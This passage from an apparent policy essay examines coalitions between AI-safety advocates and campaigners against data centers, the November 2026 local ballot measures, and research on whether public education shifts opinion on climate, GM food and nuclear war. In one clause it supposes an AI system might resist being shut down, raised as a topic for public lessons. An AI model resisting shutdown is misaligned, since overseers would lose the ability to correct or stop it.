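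But almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell brought up water, and some AI safety advocates think the water problem is greatly exaggerated. Understanding AI makes the same argument, since factories, farms and leisure use far more water. An advocate who keeps this view to herself gains allies whose main argument she thinks is wrong, and Nate Soares has called that kind of alliance dishonest, but if she speaks up, she helps the data center's developer. Electricity is easier to agree on, since data centers use a lot of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of upgrades on to all their customers.

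Many local campaigners and labor activists are just as doubtful about extinction. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Bernie Sanders's comments on existential risk had alienated some people on the labor left. They think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, whereas safety advocates worry about rapid improvement. Schneier and Nathan Sanders approve of the campaigns against data centers, but they regard the concentration of wealth and power as the real danger and call talk of superintelligence in elections hyperbolic. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, attended a protest in Britain that a safety group and a left-wing group organized together. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and disliked the general hostility to big technology companies.

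Residents and AI safety advocates also want different things once a project is canceled. A resident who has stopped the data center next door can stop campaigning, and some probably will. Understanding AI cites a Wired article that found almost no opposition to factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers. These factories matter as much to AI as data centers do, but they don't usually bother the neighbors in the same way.

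If the bill passed, its conditions might divide the coalition further. Daniel would want Congress to lift the halt as soon as good safety rules were in force, even if electricity prices were still rising. A campaigner worried about prices might want to lift it once companies paid for their own power, whether or not anyone had tested their models. The bill avoids this disagreement by requiring that all its conditions be met, which is a sensible way to hold the coalition together but makes the halt hard to end. In early 2026 the bill seemed unlikely to pass, and one forecaster put its chances at "less than zero."

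Some groups have still cooperated. In 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which was fighting to stop studios from replacing its members with digital copies, endorsed a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 and finds that voters favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other counts of the measures run as high as 47, partly because definitions differ.

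Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, that 77 percent of the 265,967 votes cast on local data center moratoriums favored some kind of restriction. Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, approved outright bans with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. The places that voted aren't typical of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people are already angry. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures.

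The results are hard to reconcile with the Rainey Center's belief that opposition collapses when people hear the facts. Mother Jones cites an estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That estimate may be too high, since it comes from Data Center Resistance, which opposes the companies, and advertisements aren't neutral lessons. Still, voters in these towns had probably heard the case for data centers many times by November.

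Voters mostly approved measures that dealt with everyday concerns. The National Law Review lists electricity demand, building size, the use of farmland, and residents' say in decisions, but not AI safety. Many measures applied only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or lasted for a limited period, such as 180 days. One Kansas community placed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A campaign to slow AI would have little reason to base a ban on water use, since a company could meet that limit with a different cooling system and train the same model.

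A 25-megawatt cap on electricity is closer to what Maria wants, because the biggest training projects need far more. But Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because of delays at their largest ones, and some of those smaller sites would fit under the cap.

These details count against David Krueger's view that the votes were really about pausing AI, and in favor of the Center for AI Safety's more cautious view. They don't settle the matter, because people can vote for a limit on water for reasons unrelated to water. A voter who feared superintelligence, for example, could vote only on the measure offered. Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest that opposing a data center may feel to some people like the only concrete way to express anger about AI.

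The organizers' accounts suggest other motives. Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter, who went door to door in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. He sees the campaign as part of a long struggle over who has to live with pollution, since companies often choose Black neighborhoods for their sites. Many of these campaigners want a say in what companies build near them, which even strict federal testing of AI models wouldn't give them.

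Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winners of congressional races who had campaigned for a federal data center moratorium. Many other issues, including views of President Trump, also affected those races, so the victories don't show that the moratorium was popular. The exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor asked about the two together, so it doesn't show how much each mattered to voters.

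Arkansas and North Dakota are due to vote on further data center measures in December. Pollsters there could ask people to explain their vote in their own words, then ask whether they would change it if the company guaranteed their electricity rates, or if the government required safety tests for the AI running in the data center.

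## What public education did in earlier disputes over technology

Scientists, governments and campaigners have spent decades teaching the public about nuclear weapons, climate change and genetically modified (GM) food. Nobody has yet done the same for catastrophic AI risk, so studies of AI can't show what decades of teaching would achieve. The information-deficit model and most of the case against it also came from arguments over public resistance to such technologies.

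### The information-deficit model and its critics

In the 1980s, scientists and governments in North America and Europe feared that the public was losing faith in science and that research budgets would suffer. In 1988 Jon Miller in the United States and John Durant's group in Britain put together a quiz to measure how much science people knew. It used true-or-false statements such as "all radioactivity is man-made," and national surveys used versions of it for years. The public turned out to know little textbook science. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues explain in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008) that many people concluded the public resisted nuclear energy, microwave cooking and genetic science out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and would move closer to expert opinion if it understood these technologies.

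The original model predicted that education would make people calmer, while ControlAI and MIRI expect it to make them more alarmed. Evidence against the model counts against both predictions.

The British sociologist Brian Wynne rejected the model after studying sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England. Rain after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident left radioactive cesium on the hills, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Government scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks, but on some farms the restrictions lasted for years. The scientists had assumed that cesium would behave as it does in clay soils, but the hills had acid, peaty soil, from which the grass kept absorbing it. They also ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep graze. Many farmers suspected that some of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, whose operators they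 already distrusted.

A lesson on radioactivity wouldn't have removed these doubts, which were about whether the experts knew the area and were telling the truth. Wynne concluded that people judge scientific advice partly by the record of the institution giving it. That is sensible for anyone who can't check the science, including most people who hear an AI company's warnings. Wynne also argued that laypeople often know things the experts don't, but this applies less well to superintelligence, because nobody has the experience with superintelligent machines that a farmer gains from forty years of watching sheep graze.

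### What 193 surveys found

Wynne's work was a close study of one community, and critics of the deficit model have often preferred such studies to surveys. Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys, carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004, to test whether people who know more about science like it more. They adjusted for age, sex and education, and measured the relationship as a standardized coefficient, which works much like a correlation. Zero means that knowledge and attitudes are unrelated, and 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

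The coefficient averaged 0.08 across every kind of knowledge and attitude. It was higher when both the quiz and the attitude questions were about science in general. The table gives the coefficients for this combination and three others, calculated from the paper's statistical model.

| Knowledge tested | Attitude measured | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
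| General science | GM food | 0.03 |
| General science | Science and the environment | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 |

The largest figure means that someone whose quiz score was one standard deviation above average would typically view science more favorably than about 56 percent of people, instead of 50. The relationship is weak but hard to dismiss as a fluke, since it barely changed over 15 years and differed little between countries. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis, found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

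General science knowledge barely predicted people's views on GM food, while knowledge of genetics predicted them better. Allum and colleagues describe the link between genetics knowledge and views on GM food as about as strong as the link between general science knowledge and general attitudes to science, but their coefficients show it is half as strong. Still, an advocate of education about AI catastrophe can reasonably conclude that a programming course is a poor substitute for a lesson on why a system might resist being shut down.

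The surveys are less useful to that advocate for predicting which way opinions would change. On most subjects, people who knew more were slightly more favorable to the technology, as in the German survey in which people who felt readier to use AI saw less risk in it. But Allum and colleagues cite British research in which people who knew more science were less favorable to research on human embryos. They also cite a 1992 study by Martin and Tait, who found that people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to feel strongly about it, some in favor and some against. Teaching people about AI could likewise strengthen opinions on both sides without changing the average.

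None of these surveys can show that learning science changed anyone's attitude. People who already like science may simply learn more of it.

### Climate change

The dispute over climate change offers both a well-known survey that counts against the deficit model and a set of experiments that support it.

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their knowledge of basic science and their ability to solve mathematical word problems. People with higher scores were slightly less concerned about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for mathematical skill. If ignorance kept concern low, they should have been more concerned.

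People's values mattered far more. On average, hierarchical individualists, who are comfortable with clear differences in social rank and dislike collective interference in individual decisions, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15. Egalitarian communitarians, who want less inequality and more collective provision for people's needs, rated it at 7.4. Egalitarians with higher test scores were slightly more concerned (a correlation of 0.08), while individualists with higher scores were slightly less so (−0.12). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among people who were good at science and mathematics. The same was true for nuclear power.

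Kahan and colleagues think people are looking after their own interests. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over it. Coworkers may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming, or a professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who reason well are better at finding evidence for what their group already believes. In Science News' *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia adds that some scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to come up with counterarguments.

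The paper's title claims more than its data support. Kahan and colleagues surveyed each person once, so they can't show that learning science polarized anybody. The correlations are also tiny, with test scores accounting for only about 1 percent of the differences in concern within each group. The survey is good evidence that scientific ignorance doesn't explain why Americans disagree about climate change, but much weaker evidence that teaching them science would make the disagreement worse.

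Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, taught people about global warming in a series of seven experiments. They first confirmed that virtually no Americans could explain how it works. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases absorb some of that radiation, so heat escapes to space more slowly. In four of the experiments, participants received between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction on this mechanism. They understood it better afterward, and the improvement lasted. Conservatives and liberals alike also became more inclined to accept that climate change is real.

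In another experiment, people read seven relevant statistics with no explanation of the mechanism, and they too became more accepting of climate change. In the last experiment, people read misleading statistics and became less accepting of it and much less confident in their own knowledge. People were evidently willing to change their minds in response to information, whether or not it was any good.

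These findings are compatible with Kahan's, partly because the two teams measured different kinds of knowledge. Kahan's quiz had questions about electrons and antibiotics, which a person can answer without knowing why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Allum and colleagues' figures on GM food also suggest that specific knowledge matters more than general knowledge.

Kahan and colleagues recorded opinions that people had formed over years of talking to friends and following the news, while Ranney and Clark taught people one thing and then asked for their opinions again, in a setting where their coworkers wouldn't hear the answer. Liberals and conservatives can both become more accepting of the fact that the climate is warming after a lesson and still disagree widely. Accepting the warming is also different from rating it as a serious risk.

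In *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan said that more information could help resolve the conflict over climate change, as long as no group feels it would betray its own side by accepting the evidence.

By 2016, scientists had been explaining climate change to the public for more than 25 years, but Americans still disagreed about its cause. In a poll from that spring, reported by Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, 56 percent of Americans said that people cause most global warming, compared with 26 percent of conservative Republicans. Opponents had been spreading their own account of the climate for much of those 25 years, so the poll can't show what the scientists' efforts would have achieved unopposed. Public education about AI will also face opposition.

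AI is in one respect an easier subject for public education than climate change, because Americans were less divided by party over it in 2026. If Kahan is right, education will do more if it comes before people see worry about AI as a sign of someone's party. That may happen soon, since liberals have grown more worried since 2023 and conservatives have not.

In other respects AI is harder to teach than climate change. A teacher can tell students that nearly all climate scientists agree on the cause of warming, but AI researchers have no such agreement about the risk of extinction. The teacher can also connect warming to heat waves and floods that people have seen, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Finally, some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the companies that sell it, while the best-known climate warnings come from scientists, and oil companies spent years casting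 doubt on them.

### Genetically modified food

Teaching people how genetic modification works tends to make them like it more, as the deficit model predicts. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) taught undergraduates the science behind GM food during a five-week study. The students came to view GM food more favorably, see less risk in it and be more willing to eat it.

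In Britain, opinion moved the other way during GM Nation?, a national debate in the summer of 2003. The government funded it while deciding whether to allow commercial growing of GM crops. The organizers held hundreds of public meetings and received about 37,000 questionnaires, most of them hostile to the crops. Those answers are weak evidence of how information affects opinion, since people who give up an evening to discuss GM crops usually have strong opinions already.

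The organizers knew this, so they also recruited 77 people who weren't active in the dispute. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject for themselves, then met again. By the second meeting they were more worried about the risks, especially unknown long-term effects on health. They were also more willing to accept that GM technology could help medicine and poor countries, but they doubted it would do much for them.

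The exercise had only 77 participants and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how large the change was. British newspapers had also been campaigning against GM food for years, and some of what participants read in those two weeks was probably hostile. Still, the difference in direction makes sense. The American students learned how scientists move a gene from one organism to another. The British groups asked who would profit, what nobody yet knew, and whether regulators would tell them if something went wrong, and learning more about those questions can leave people more worried.

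An AI course could resemble the American study by teaching people how a language model predicts the next word, or the British debate by discussing who controls AI companies. But discussion doesn't always increase worry. People who took part in the Meta forum and the Swiss citizens' assembly liked AI more afterwards.

The lesson about trust seems to apply to AI more than any other lesson from this case. In 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people. When officials and companies said soon afterward that GM food was safe too, people didn't need to know any genetics to be suspicious.

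The case also suggests that a danger can seem urgent while it is still hypothetical. Nobody has shown that eating an approved GM food made anyone ill, yet millions of Europeans refused to buy it. The pattern may hold only when the danger concerns something familiar, like food, and people can avoid it by choosing another product, which they could not do with a superintelligent AI.

A major difference between the disputes over GM food and AI is how far scientists agree. They broadly agree that approved GM foods are as safe as other foods, so reassuring students brings them closer to expert opinion. Experts are divided on AI catastrophe, and alarming students about it brings them closer to some experts and further from others. Party affiliation also mattered much less in Britain's dispute over GM food than in America's over the climate. That may have left people in Britain freer to change their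 minds, but they still became more suspicious.

### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, the American television network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched it, more than had ever watched a television film. An AI campaign is unlikely to reach so many people at once with a single message.

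Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the buildup of nuclear weapons, expected the film to win over the public. They organized viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. Members of one physicians' group appeared on more than 150 television programs around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives feared much the same effect, and the publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria."

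Both sides were wrong about the effect of *The Day After*. *Before and after The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports national telephone surveys conducted on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. The film did not transform people's views of weapons or nuclear war, and no new antinuclear movement followed. The one surprise was that opinion shifted in favor of President Reagan, though many viewers might have been expected to blame his policies. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, perhaps from the same research, in which support for a nuclear freeze did not change after the film. In another poll, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies afterward, and more thought that war was unlikely.

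The film could not have raised support for a freeze by much, because as many as 8 in 10 Americans already favored one in 1982. About as many doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to it. Viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Reagan made the same point two days after the broadcast, when he said that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know."

People could also accept everything in the film and draw opposite conclusions. Freeze campaigners thought it showed that the superpowers should stop building weapons. Secretary of State George Shultz, interviewed on ABC right after the film, agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said the United States kept its weapons to prevent it. A television news program followed two families who disagreed before the broadcast. Afterward, the family that favored a freeze expected the film to rouse the public, and the other family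 called it propaganda.

Yet the film did have an effect. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward. They asked less about policy and more about what people felt and intended to do. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more prominent in people's minds, and more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities. But they also felt less able to help prevent a war, thought themselves less likely to survive one, and were less keen to survive it.

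Many of these changes also occurred in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the weeks of publicity, which is plausible, though those weeks were also tense, with the United States about to put new missiles in West Germany. Whatever the cause, someone who compared only viewers with nonviewers would have missed much of the change. A study of an AI campaign could have the same problem, because people who never see an advertisement may still hear their friends arguing about it.

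The two studies are consistent if people gave nuclear war higher priority for a time, thinking and worrying about it more, without changing their minds about how to prevent it. The drop in people's sense of their own influence may be part of the reason. Someone who feels more frightened and less able to help could give money to a campaign, but could also decide to think about something else. An AI lesson that ends with extinction and offers students nothing to do might have the same result.

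There is little evidence of how long the film's influence lasted. Overpeck describes a discussion with high school students six months later. One was about to vote for the first time, said nuclear weapons were a major factor, and thought the film was partly why. Another said that he and his friends had talked about the film for a few days and then lost interest. We can't tell from a few students which reaction was more common. The journalist Jonathan Schell, who spent decades warning about nuclear war, thought the public kept learning the facts and forgetting them "in a pattern of boom and bust" (quoted in SimpleStudy's *The Making of The Day After, Screening, and Controversy*). Internet searches for "AI extinction" seem to follow the same pattern on a smaller scale.

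A teacher has more to explain about AI than *The Day After* had to explain about nuclear war. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no serious expert thought that a full nuclear exchange would be harmless. Experts disagreed about how to prevent one. With AI they also disagree about whether the danger is real, so a lesson could change people's beliefs more than the film could. But even complete agreement that AI could cause extinction might leave people as divided over a ban as Americans were over the freeze. Hinton and Miotti already disagree in this way. Some Americans who feared nuclear war opposed a freeze because they didn't trust the Soviet Union, and some people who fear AI could oppose a ban because they don't trust China.

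The film may have mattered most by influencing a few powerful viewers. WGBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) features the television producer and professor David Craig, whose book credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed," and Overpeck reports that Reagan became convinced that nobody could win a nuclear war. Reagan still went ahead with the missiles in Europe, and he sped up research on missile defense, which freeze campaigners hadn't asked for. If Craig is right, the film is a better precedent for ControlAI's private briefings of lawmakers than for its mass advertising.
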